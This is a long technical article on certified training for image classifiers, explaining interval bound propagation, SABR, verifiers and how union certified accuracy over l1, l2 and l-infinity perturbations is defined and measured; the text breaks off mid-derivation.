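# Union robustness in certified training: what it means to be provably robust to several perturbation types at once, and how it is measured

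## Background: perturbation balls, certificates and certified training

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images, into a fixed list of classes. It has union robustness at a given image if its answer is correct and no small change of any of several specified kinds can alter that answer. Certified training is a family of methods for producing neural networks whose robustness to such changes can later be proved. Researchers developed most of the techniques for one kind of change at a time, and work on several kinds at once, such as *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024), reuses nearly all of them.

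A neural network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits, so it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the margin negative.

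### The l1, l2 and l-infinity balls

"Slightly" is usually defined by an lp ball, the set of all inputs whose distance from the original, in the lp norm, is at most a radius eps. A network receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers.

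The l-infinity norm is the largest single change in the list. At a radius of 8/255, the adversary may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The result looks like faint noise over the whole picture.

The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes. A radius of 1 allows one value to change from black to full brightness, or ten values to change by 0.1 each. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, the same total change moves each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step, so an l1 adversary does best with a few large changes.

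The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Because of the squaring, one large change adds more to the norm than many small changes with the same total. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary can shift a single value by half its range, or every value in the image by about 2.3 brightness steps, which is a far larger total change. An l2 attack therefore tends to spread its changes across the image, though it can still concentrate them on the part that matters most.

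### Attacks above, proofs below

For a given ball, a network's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs whose margin stays positive everywhere in the ball. Nobody can normally compute it for networks of useful size. Most of these networks use the ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method has a running time that stays manageable as the network grows.

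Researchers report two numbers, one on either side of the true robust accuracy. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the attacks they tried did not succeed. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the network's loss and pulls it back into the ball whenever it strays outside. A stronger attack can only lower empirical robust accuracy, so the figure is an upper bound on the true value. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of PGD missing a perturbation that fools the network. On one image of a handwritten eight, 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts failed to fool a small network at radius 0.1, while exhaustive search found a perturbation in the same ball that the network classified as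 a two.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, has certified the entire perturbation ball. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the network may be robust on an input even when the verifier fails to find a proof. The certificates here are deterministic, unlike the probabilistic ones that randomized smoothing produces.

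The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack varies widely. For one CIFAR-10 network at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports 39.5% on 200 test images for both certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD, so the true robust accuracy on those images is 39.5%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, for a network trained only to resist attacks at the same radius, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. That network's true robust accuracy could be nearly anything between these two figures, though the attack results make a high value plausible.

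### Interval bound propagation on a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the least computationally demanding way to look for a certificate. It sends a box through the network instead of a single input, with an interval for every coordinate. A linear layer with weights W and offset b maps the centre of the box to W times the centre plus b, and multiplies its radius by |W|, the matrix of absolute weights. A ReLU acts on the two ends of each interval separately. The output intervals give a lower bound on the margin, and the certificate is complete if that bound is positive. Gowal and colleagues estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

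Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

- h1 = relu(x1 − x2)
- h2 = relu(x1 + x2)
- margin = h1 + h2 − 1

At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1 and the margin is 1. If an l-infinity adversary can move each coordinate by up to 0.1, x1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic then bounds both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 within [0.8, 1.2]. The ReLUs leave these intervals unchanged because they are positive, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

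The true minimum is 0.8. As long as both units are active, x2 cancels and the margin is 2·x1 − 1, which is smallest at x1 = 0.9. IBP misses the cancellation because it minimizes each hidden unit independently. h1 is smallest when x2 = 0.1 and h2 when x2 = −0.1, so no single input minimizes both.

For a general radius eps, the IBP bound is 1 − 4·eps and the true minimum is 1 − 2·eps (for eps up to 0.5). So IBP certifies this input at every radius below 0.25, while the network is robust at every radius below 0.5. At 0.3, for instance, the network is robust because the true minimum is 0.4, but IBP cannot certify this because its bound is −0.2.

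The slack grows with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, measured that most linear and convolutional layers inflate a box by a factor of 10 to 100. The ReLUs shrink the box, but not enough to offset this growth unless training has targeted these bounds. IBP adds more slack when the adversary's set is not a box. It has to replace an l2 ball with the box that encloses it, including corners that the l2 adversary can never reach.

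### Training against a bound

On an ordinary network, then, IBP proves next to nothing. Certified training changes the network until the bounds become useful. Its starting point is the min-max objective of robust training:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, f(x′) for its logits, y for the correct class and L for the loss, usually cross-entropy. The inner maximum is the worst loss the adversary can cause, and computing it exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training substitutes the loss at a point that an attack found, which can only be too low. IBP training substitutes a value that can only be too high:

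IBP loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(u_i)), summed over the wrong classes i

where u_i is the IBP upper bound on how far logit i can exceed the correct logit. On the small network at radius 0.3 the true worst-case loss is 0.51 and the IBP loss is 0.80. Gradient descent on that inflated figure lowers the real risk and tightens the bound at the same time.

The optimization is delicate, so Gowal and colleagues had to start at radius zero and raise it slowly while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss. With that schedule they cut the verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from the previous best of 78.22% to 67.96%, a certified accuracy of about 32%. Oddly, training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results. Müller and colleagues, like Jovanović and others before them, attribute this to the optimization problem, which tighter bounds make too hard to solve.

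The price of IBP training is accuracy on unaltered images. A network that must keep whole boxes small at every layer learns to ignore much of its input, and much of what it ignores is useful. SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), the method that Müller and colleagues proposed, attacks this problem by propagating a smaller box:

1. Choose a fraction λ of the radius and set τ = λ·eps.
2. Run a PGD attack to find a high-loss point in the full ball.
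3. Move that point inwards, if necessary, until a box of radius τ around it fits inside the ball.
4. Propagate only this small box with IBP, and train on the resulting loss.

On the small network, with eps = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, an attack might find (0.7, 0). Step 3 moves the centre to (0.8, 0), and IBP on the small box gives a lower bound of 0.2 on the margin. This is still below the true value of 0.4, but much closer to it than the −0.2 from the whole box. The loss falls from 0.80 to 0.60. With λ = 1, SABR is plain IBP training, and as λ shrinks to zero it becomes adversarial training.

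SABR gives up soundness during training. Its loss no longer bounds the true worst case, because the small box covers only part of the ball and the attack may have missed the worst point. This is acceptable because the guarantee comes from a verifier run after training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 79.24% clean accuracy and 62.84% certified accuracy, against 66.84% and 52.85% for IBP. At 8/255, the gain in certified accuracy was only 0.16 points.

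### Verification after training

A SABR network needs a more precise verifier than IBP. When Müller and colleagues lowered λ, the share of images that IBP could certify dropped quickly, even though they had trained with IBP bounds. The share that a precise verifier could certify rose at first and fell only once λ became too small.

The precise verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, typically with linear functions of the input, which preserve relations between units that a box loses. On the small network, linear bounds recover 2·x1 − 1 exactly. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and keeps splitting those that remain unresolved. Splitting improves even crude bounds. On the small network at radius 0.3, IBP fails on the whole box but succeeds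 on both halves when the box is split at x2 = 0. In the half where x2 is positive, h1 is at least 0.4 and h2 is at least 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.1. The same bound holds in the other half by symmetry.

Verifiers for large networks usually split on whether a ReLU is active or outputs zero, rather than on an input, and the ReLU is linear in each case. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced a fast way to include these case constraints in the linear bounds. The resulting method is complete, meaning that it settles every question given unlimited time, and it still gives valid bounds if stopped early. The program alpha-beta-CROWN builds on this method and is now commonly used to certify trained networks.

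A verifier needs to split only the ReLUs whose input can change sign within the ball, but each one can double the number of cases. This explains the 1.2% certified for the adversarially trained network above. Using interval bounds at radius 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that 65.5% of ReLUs were undecided in an adversarially trained network, compared with 3.67% in a SABR network and 1.18% in an IBP network.

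Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network, since an image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) allowed alpha-beta-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image, and verifying their selected SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours in total. With a limit of 100 seconds, verification took 227 hours and the ranking of the best configurations did not change.

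### Single-norm certified training in 2026

Most methods since SABR also mix an attack loss with an IBP loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the two. CC-Dist (De Palma) and AD-CERT (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*) also train the network to imitate the features or output probabilities of a teacher, an adversarially trained network that is itself almost impossible to certify. SortNet instead uses an architecture that guarantees no logit can change by more than the largest change to the input, so a margin above twice the radius is a certificate.

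CIFAR-10, l-infinity ball; each cell gives clean accuracy / certified accuracy in percent:

| Method | Source of the figures | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | De Palma | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
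| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 |

At the small radius, certified accuracy has improved over IBP by roughly nine points and clean accuracy by ten or more. At 8/255 there has been hardly any improvement. A carefully tuned IBP network comes within half a point of the best ReLU result, which is less than four points above what Gowal and colleagues certified in 2018. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at that radius, because SortNet clearly leads there.

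The small differences in the table are unreliable. Kaulen and colleagues ignore gaps of up to half a percentage point, because retraining the same configuration with another random seed can shift the result by about that much. Tuning matters even more. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist at 2/255 in their own pipeline, with a different teacher, it certified 59.80% of the images instead of the published 64.60%. The absolute levels are probably a little high too, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues got consistently worse results at 2/255 when they chose settings on separate validation images.

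The leading deterministic methods for the l2 ball limit the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, with distance measured in the l2 norm. They make little use of IBP. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz-constrained networks to billions of parameters and reports the best results on nearly every measure it compares. One earlier network in that comparison, AOL Large, certifies 64.0% of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius of 36/255 and 49.0% at 108/255. These designs fix the norm before training starts. Müller and colleagues make the same point about SortNet, which can guarantee robustness to only one perturbation type at a time.

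## What union robustness means, and what it is not

Every certificate discussed so far covers one ball. An attacker who cannot fool an l-infinity-trained network with faint noise may still fool it with large changes to a few pixels, which the l-infinity certificate does not cover.

Let S_1, ..., S_n be perturbation sets, each containing the changes δ that the attacker may add to an input. Together they form the union threat model. A classifier f has union robustness at an input x with correct class y if

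f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S_1 ∪ ... ∪ S_n

When the sets are lp balls, a list of radii called the budget defines them. The budget (8/255, 0.5, 1.0), in the order l-infinity, l2, l1, allows any change that alters no entry by more than 8/255, has an l2 norm of at most 0.5, or has an l1 norm of at most 1.0. All three balls include the zero change, so a classifier that misclassifies the unaltered image is not robust on that image to any of the three perturbation types.

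In the union threat model, the attacker picks one type of change for each image, l1, l2 or l-infinity, and does not add them together. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024), a method for adversarial training against several norms, describes this threat model as requiring robustness in the three regions "simultaneously", meaning that the same network must withstand each type of change. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) also studies an attacker who mixes types, for example 40% of an l-infinity change with 60% of an l1 change. Such a mixture can lie outside the union. Against a linear classifier, it is no more effective than the stronger of the two full-strength changes, because it lowers the margin by a weighted average of what they would achieve. The paper's CIFAR-10 network behaved almost like a linear one in this respect, with an accuracy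 of 61.1% under attacks from the union and 58.0% under mixtures.

### From one image to a percentage

The worst point in a union of sets is the worst point in one of them, so a verifier can handle the balls one at a time, and a union certificate is one certificate per ball. The certificates may come from different programs, provided they all concern the same network and the same image. Jiang and Singh (2024) introduced the training framework CURE in *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* and later extended it with Cheung. Its evaluation follows this pattern, running alpha-beta-CROWN separately for each norm on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

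Write c_i(x) = 1 if the network classifies x correctly and the verifier has a certificate for S_i, and c_i(x) = 0 otherwise. Then:

- certified accuracy for S_i: A_i = average over x of c_i(x)
- union certified accuracy: U = average over x of min_i c_i(x)

To compute union accuracy, one checks each image against all the perturbation sets, then counts the images that are robust to every set. Reporting the smallest per-norm accuracy as the union accuracy reverses this order, because it averages over images before taking the minimum over sets. The result is at best exactly right and otherwise too high.

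The verdicts also have to be of the same type, either all certificates or all attack results. The fraction of images that have an l-infinity certificate and survived an l2 attack is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true union robust accuracy.

Ten images are enough to show how much the order matters. Suppose the verifier returned these results for two networks, A and B, with a tick for each certificate:

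| Network and norm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, l-infinity | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| A, l2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 7 |
| A, l1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 8 |
| **A, all three** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | **6** |
| B, l-infinity | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
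| B, l2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |
| B, l1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | 8 |
| **B, all three** | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | **1** |

Networks A and B both have per-norm accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, but the union certified accuracy is 60% for A and 10% for B. A's failures under the three norms fall largely on the same images, whereas B fails on different images for each norm. One cannot tell from the per-norm accuracies alone which pattern a network has.

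### What the per-norm accuracies do settle

They do give limits. An image in the union count has a certificate for every set, so U cannot exceed any A_i. An image outside the count lacks at least one certificate, so the number of such images is at most the number of missing certificates. Together:

1 − Σ (1 − A_i) ≤ U ≤ min_i A_i

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. Networks A and B sit exactly at the two ends, 60% and 1 − (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 10%, so no formula based on the per-norm accuracies alone can do better.

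When the individual accuracies are high, the range of possible union accuracy is narrow. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Jiang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 97.0%, 96.5% and 95.0% for an l-infinity-trained network at (0.1, 0.5, 1.0). The union must therefore lie between 88.5% and 95.0%, and its measured value is 94.9%. On CIFAR-10 at (8/255, 0.5, 1.0), CURE-Max, a version of their method, has certified accuracies of 33.9%, 19.5% and 21.6%. The errors sum to 225%, so the union can lie anywhere between zero and 19.5%, and its measured value is 16.8%.

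Clean accuracy gives a higher lower limit on union accuracy. A misclassified image counts as an error for every norm, so the sum of errors over n norms includes it n times instead of once. Correcting for this gives U ≥ C − Σ (C − A_i), where C is the clean accuracy on the same images. CURE's l-infinity baseline on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) has a clean accuracy of 79.2% and per-norm accuracies of 60.3%, 67.3% and 75.9%. The simple lower limit is 3.5% and the corrected one is 45.1%, assuming that the clean figure also holds for the verified images. The measured union accuracy is 60.3%, equal to the upper limit.

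That is typical of the smaller budget. In six of the seven CIFAR-10 rows that Jiang and colleagues report for it, the union accuracy equals the l-infinity accuracy exactly, and in the seventh it is 0.1 points lower, or one image in 1,000. None of the three balls contains another, but nearly every image with an l-infinity certificate also had the other two, so for these networks the union accuracy adds almost no information beyond the l-infinity accuracy.

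### Worst case and average

Tramèr and Boneh define two ways of scoring a classifier against several perturbation sets. Let R(S) be the share of inputs for which some change in S causes an error. Then:

- worst-case risk: R_max = R(S_1 ∪ ... ∪ S_n)
- average risk: R_avg = (1/n) Σ R(S_i)

Union accuracy is 1 − R_max. The average risk, R_avg, is the error rate when the perturbation type is chosen uniformly at random and the attacker then finds the worst perturbation of that type. An image that withstands two types out of three counts as two thirds of a correct image in average accuracy and as zero in union accuracy. R_max is therefore never smaller than R_avg. Tramèr and Boneh think the average shows a trade-off between perturbation types more clearly, but they consider the worst case a more natural measure for security because an attacker can choose the type. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020),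 in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, also take the worst case over the union as the goal. They observed that training on combined attacks often produced networks that were strong against some types and weak against others.

For two perturbation sets, the gap between average and union accuracy is half the share of images that withstand exactly one of them, because each such image counts as half in the average and not at all in the union. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network trained only against l-infinity attacks scored 44.9% on average over l-infinity and l1 attacks and 16.4% on the union, so 57% of the images withstood one kind of attack but not the other. The network they trained on the stronger of the two attacks for each image scored 64.1% and 61.1%, so that share was only 6%. They concluded that most images are robust to all perturbation types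 or to none, which fits the figures for this network but not for the one trained against l-infinity alone.

Choosing networks by their average can go badly wrong. The table shows five of CURE's CIFAR-10 results at (8/255, 0.5, 1.0), with the average taken over the three per-norm certified accuracies:

| Network | Average over norms (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|
| l2 training only | 44.1 | 0.0 |
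| CURE-Joint | 32.2 | 21.4 |
| CURE-Finetune | 31.9 | 29.3 |
| CURE-Scratch | 31.4 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Max | 25.0 | 16.8 |

The l2 network has the best average by a wide margin, but its certified union accuracy is zero. The verifier found no l-infinity certificate for any of its images, and an image counts towards union accuracy only if it is certified for l-infinity, l2 and l1.

CURE-Joint, which trains on a weighted sum of the losses for the different norms, comes out slightly ahead of CURE-Finetune, which starts from an l-infinity-trained network. The lead of 0.3 points amounts to about nine certificates out of 3,000 verification attempts and means little. On the union, CURE-Finetune leads by 7.9 points, or 79 images. The two networks collect almost the same number of certificates, but CURE-Joint's are spread over more images. Between 16% and 32% of its images have a certificate for one or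 two norms but not for all three. For CURE-Finetune the share is between 4% and 8%. (The exact shares would require the verdicts for each image.)

Average accuracy also depends on which perturbation types are included. Jiang and Singh first published results for l-infinity and l2 alone, at the same two radii, and there the l2 network averaged 28.3%, behind three of the CURE variants. Adding an l1 ball, on which the l2 network does well, moved it to first place. Its union accuracy was 0.0% with two norms and remained 0.0% with three, because adding a perturbation set to the union can never raise union accuracy.

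### All certificates must concern the same classifier

Tramèr and Boneh's separately trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 71.0% accuracy against l-infinity attacks and 66.2% against l1 attacks. A single network that matched both would have a union accuracy of 66.2% if its failures overlapped as much as possible. The best single network they trained reached a union accuracy of 61.1%. Keeping both separately trained networks and using whichever suits the attack therefore seems natural.

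The system receives only the altered image, so it has no direct way to tell which kind of change the attacker made. Sending every image to the l-infinity specialist leaves the system open to l1 attacks. Averaging the logits may be even worse. Suppose that on an image with l-infinity noise, the l-infinity specialist has a margin of +1 and the l1 specialist a margin of −3, and that the values are reversed when the same image has an l1 change instead. If the highest-scoring wrong class is the same for both networks, the averaged margin is −1 in both cases, so the combination fails against both attacks even though each network withstands one. Tramèr and Boneh warn that this can happen with ensembles.

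Certificates do not solve the problem. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, examined cascades, which try several networks in a fixed order. The cascade gives the answer of the first network that has a certificate at the input it receives, and it treats that certificate as its own. Their counterexample needs two networks and two nearby inputs:

1. At the original input x, network 1 has no certificate. Network 2 predicts the correct class and has one, so the cascade returns the correct class, marked as certified.
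2. At the altered input x′, inside the ball around x, network 1 predicts a wrong class and has a certificate there. The cascade stops at network 1 and returns the wrong class.

The attacker changed which network answers. Both verifiers were correct, because network 1 never had a certificate at x, and network 2 still gives the correct answer at x′, as its certificate guarantees.

The failure also occurs outside contrived examples. Mangal and colleagues attacked cascades that other researchers had built for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found adversarial examples for up to 88% of the images that a cascade classified correctly and marked as certified. One cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 97% had 11% accuracy under attack. In almost all their experiments, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single member. Each of these cascades covered only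 one norm. A cascade of an l-infinity specialist and an l2 specialist is vulnerable in the same way, because its members need to agree even less.

Combining networks can work in some cases. Mangal and colleagues give a voting scheme whose certificates are sound because they account for how every vote could change. Tramèr and Boneh describe a case where the system can recognize the attack. Their rotated and shifted images have black pixels at the edges, so a simple rule can send those images to a network trained on rotations and the rest to the l-infinity network. On CIFAR-10, this would give an average accuracy of about 77%, the highest the two specialists allow. The specialists need not succeed on the same images, so their accuracies of 71.0% and about 82.6% do not determine the union accuracy, but the limits above place it somewhere between 54% and 71%.

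### Splitting the union error

For two norms q and r, the union error splits into two parts that do not overlap. An image fails the union test either because it is not robust in the r-ball, or because it is robust there but not in the q-ball. So:

union error = R_r + share of images robust in the r-ball but not in the q-ball

The identity holds whichever norm one starts from, and for certificates as well as for true robustness. CURE-Max at (8/255, 0.5, 1.0) has a union error of 83.2%, which is the sum of the 66.1% of images without an l-infinity certificate and the 17.1% that have one but lack a certificate for another norm. Starting from l2, the sum is 80.5% plus 2.7%. Half of the images with an l-infinity certificate therefore lack one for another norm, while most of those with an l2 certificate are certified for every norm.

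Jiang and colleagues build their theoretical argument on this split and call the added share the alignment error. If the alignment error is zero, the union error equals R_r, where r is the norm with the larger error, and the union accuracy reaches its upper limit. If the failures for the two norms overlap as little as possible, the errors add up and the union accuracy falls to its lower limit. The alignment error therefore cannot be determined from the per-norm accuracies alone.

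Their printed definition, however, has the wrong quantifier. It counts an image if *there exists* a point in the r-ball that the network classifies correctly and a point in the q-ball that it classifies incorrectly. Robustness in the r-ball requires the network to classify *all* points there correctly. Requiring only one correct point is a very weak condition, since the unaltered image is usually such a point. The printed version therefore also counts images that are robust in neither ball but that the network classifies correctly somewhere in the r-ball. R_r already includes those images, so the sum counts them twice.

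The excess can be large. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on CIFAR-10 without any defence, and it classified 95.7% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% under either l-infinity or l1 attacks. R_r is therefore 100%. With "for all", the alignment error is zero and the union error is 100%, the correct value. With "there exists", the alignment error is at least 95.7%, so the union error exceeds 195%.

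With the definition as printed, R_r plus the alignment error is only an upper bound on the union error, so the equality that Jiang and colleagues state is false in general. Replacing "there exists" with "for all" for the r-ball makes the equality hold. The error has little effect on the theorem they derive from it, because the theorem bounds the union error from above and this step needs only an inequality. But anyone who measures the alignment error with the printed formula would attribute failures to conflicts between the norms when those conflicts did not cause them.

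### Union, multi-norm, universal, generalized

"Multi-norm robustness" usually means union robustness when all the sets are lp balls. However, Tramèr and Boneh's union of l-infinity noise and rotations is a union threat model but not a multi-norm one. A paper can also claim multi-norm robustness based on good accuracy against each perturbation type separately, without measuring union accuracy.

"Universal" has at least three meanings in this literature. In Croce and Hein's *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019), MMR-Universal is universal because it provides guarantees for the lp balls of every p ≥ 1, including values such as 1.5 that were not used in training. This is still union robustness, but over infinitely many balls. In Jiang and Singh's *RAMP*, universal robustness means withstanding attacks and image corruptions that were absent from training.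 They measure it by average accuracy over common corruptions such as blur, reporting 75.5%, and by union accuracy over a set of unseen attacks, reporting 26.1%. Maini and colleagues use "universal robustness" for a distant goal, and work on several norms is a step towards it.

The first version of the CURE paper defined universal certified robustness more narrowly, as the average certified accuracy over geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and shearing, along with contrast and brightness. This average has the weakness described above. The l2-trained CIFAR-10 network scores 12.2% even though its certified accuracy is 0.0% for two of the three combinations of changes tested. When Jiang and colleagues revised the paper, they replaced "universal" with "generalized" in the title and stated that they did not claim universal certified robustness. Their "generalized robustness" concerns changes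 outside the union, so a high union certified accuracy does not measure or imply it.

A universal adversarial perturbation is something else again. It is a single change that an attacker prepares in advance and adds to every image. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, train networks to be provably robust against such attackers, and since Singh also co-wrote the CURE papers, the two uses of the word sit side by side in the work of one research group. The mathematical difference is again one of order:

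- universal perturbation: largest value over δ of [ average over x of the error at x + δ ]
- ordinary robustness: average over x of [ largest value over δ of the error at x + δ ]

For the same set of allowed changes, the top line can never exceed the bottom one, because an attacker who may choose a new δ for each image can always reuse the same one. A network with union certificates on most of its test images is therefore protected on those images against universal perturbations from the same sets. Protection against universal perturbations does not imply union certificates. Because it is a weaker requirement, training for it can reduce accuracy less. Xu and Singh report standard accuracy up to 10.3% higher than with traditional certified training.

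## When the union is a harder demand than one ball: the geometry of the budget

A union certificate requires more than a certificate for any single ball only if no ball in the union contains all the others. Whether one ball contains the others depends on the radii and on d, the number of input values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

### When no ball contains another

For two norms with p < q, it is enough to look at two extreme changes. A change to a single value has the same size in every norm, so the lp ball sticks out of the lq ball whenever eps-p is larger than eps-q. A change that moves all d values equally is larger in the lp norm than in the lq norm by a factor of d^(1/p − 1/q), the largest factor possible. The lq ball therefore sticks out of the lp ball whenever that factor times eps-q exceeds eps-p. Neither ball contains the other if

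eps-q < eps-p < d^(1/p − 1/q) · eps-q

*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* gives this as the condition for a non-trivial union. For l-infinity, l2 and l1 it is enough to check two pairs, because the third condition follows from them. With √3072 ≈ 55.4, the limits for CURE's two CIFAR-10 budgets are:

- (2/255, 0.25, 0.5): the l2 radius must lie between 0.008 and 0.435, and the l1 radius between 0.25 and 13.9
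- (8/255, 0.5, 1.0): the l2 radius must lie between 0.031 and 1.74, and the l1 radius between 0.5 and 27.7

Both budgets satisfy the condition, but their l1 radii are close to the lower limit, with eps-1 only twice eps-2 in each. The squared l2 norm is at most the l1 norm times the largest single change, so a change within the l1 ball can leave the l2 ball only if it moves some value by more than half the l2 radius. At the larger budget, that is 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps. The l1 ball therefore adds only changes concentrated on very few values. This fits Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, where l1 certified accuracy exceeds l2 certified accuracy in 13 of 14 rows. The exception is the l-infinity-trained network at the larger budget, with 6.0% for l2 and 3.8% for l1.

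Studies of adversarial training often use a much larger l1 radius. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) combines the same l-infinity and l2 radii, 8/255 and 0.5, with an l1 radius of 12.

The volume a ball adds to the union is a poor measure of how much harder it makes the demand. Nearly all of the l1 ball's volume lies inside the l-infinity ball, because a random point in the l1 ball changes each coordinate only slightly. At an l1 radius of 1, the largest single change in such a point is typically about 0.003, a tenth of an l-infinity radius of 8/255. But attackers do not pick points at random. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* reports that, in a test on ordinarily trained networks for four datasets, no adversarial example from the l1 attack fell inside the l-infinity ball,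 and none from the l-infinity attack fell inside the l1 ball.

Whether l2 attacks fall inside the l-infinity ball depends on the dataset and the radius. In the same test, 16% of the l2 examples on CIFAR-10 and all of them on MNIST lay inside it. Jiang and colleagues also tested MNIST, with the same l-infinity radius of 0.1 but an l2 radius of 0.5 instead of 0.3, and 98.95% of their l2 attacks ended outside the l-infinity ball. The larger radius probably explains much of the difference, since making a change two thirds larger increases its largest entry by the same proportion.

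These counts show that the attacks use different regions of the input space, but they don't measure how many additional images become vulnerable, because an image vulnerable to an l1 change may also be vulnerable to a different l-infinity change.

### The l2 ball that comes with l1 and l-infinity

If a network is robust in an l1 ball and an l-infinity ball, it is also robust in any l2 ball that fits inside their union. Proposition 3.1 in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* gives the size of the largest one. A change outside both balls must have an entry above eps-inf and a total above eps-1. The cheapest way to reach both limits is to set one value to eps-inf and spread the rest evenly over the other d − 1 values. The norm of that change is the radius:

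largest lp radius inside the union = [ eps-inf^p + (eps-1 − eps-inf)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1) ]^(1/p)

For eps-1 = 2 and eps-inf = 2/255, the l2 radius is 0.037. For eps-1 = 1 and eps-inf = 8/255, it is 0.036. In the second case, the critical change moves one value by eight brightness steps and every other value by about 0.08 of a step. An l2 ball of radius 8/255, or 0.031, already fits inside the l-infinity ball, so the l1 ball adds very little.

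The published proof has a small gap. It assumes that the entries other than the largest always sum to at least eps-1 − eps-inf, which is false when the largest entry exceeds eps-inf. The formula is still correct, because moving some of the change from the smaller entries to the largest one can only increase the norm.

An affine classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the inputs plus constants, gets a much larger l2 ball. The inputs on which the correct class beats a given rival form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If a half-space contains the l1 and l-infinity balls, it also contains every weighted average of their points. Those averages make up the convex hull of the union, so the classifier is robust on the whole hull without any further requirement. Theorem 3.1 gives the largest lp ball inside it:

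largest lp radius inside the hull = eps-1 / (k + α^q)^(1/q)

Here k is the whole part of eps-1/eps-inf, α is the fractional part, and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For l2, the formula follows from asking which affine classifier is the most exposed. Suppose the margin at the image is m and its weights are w_i. The three attackers can lower the margin by at most:

- l1: eps-1 · max |w_i|, by spending everything on the most influential value
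- l-infinity: eps-inf · Σ |w_i|, by moving every value as far as allowed
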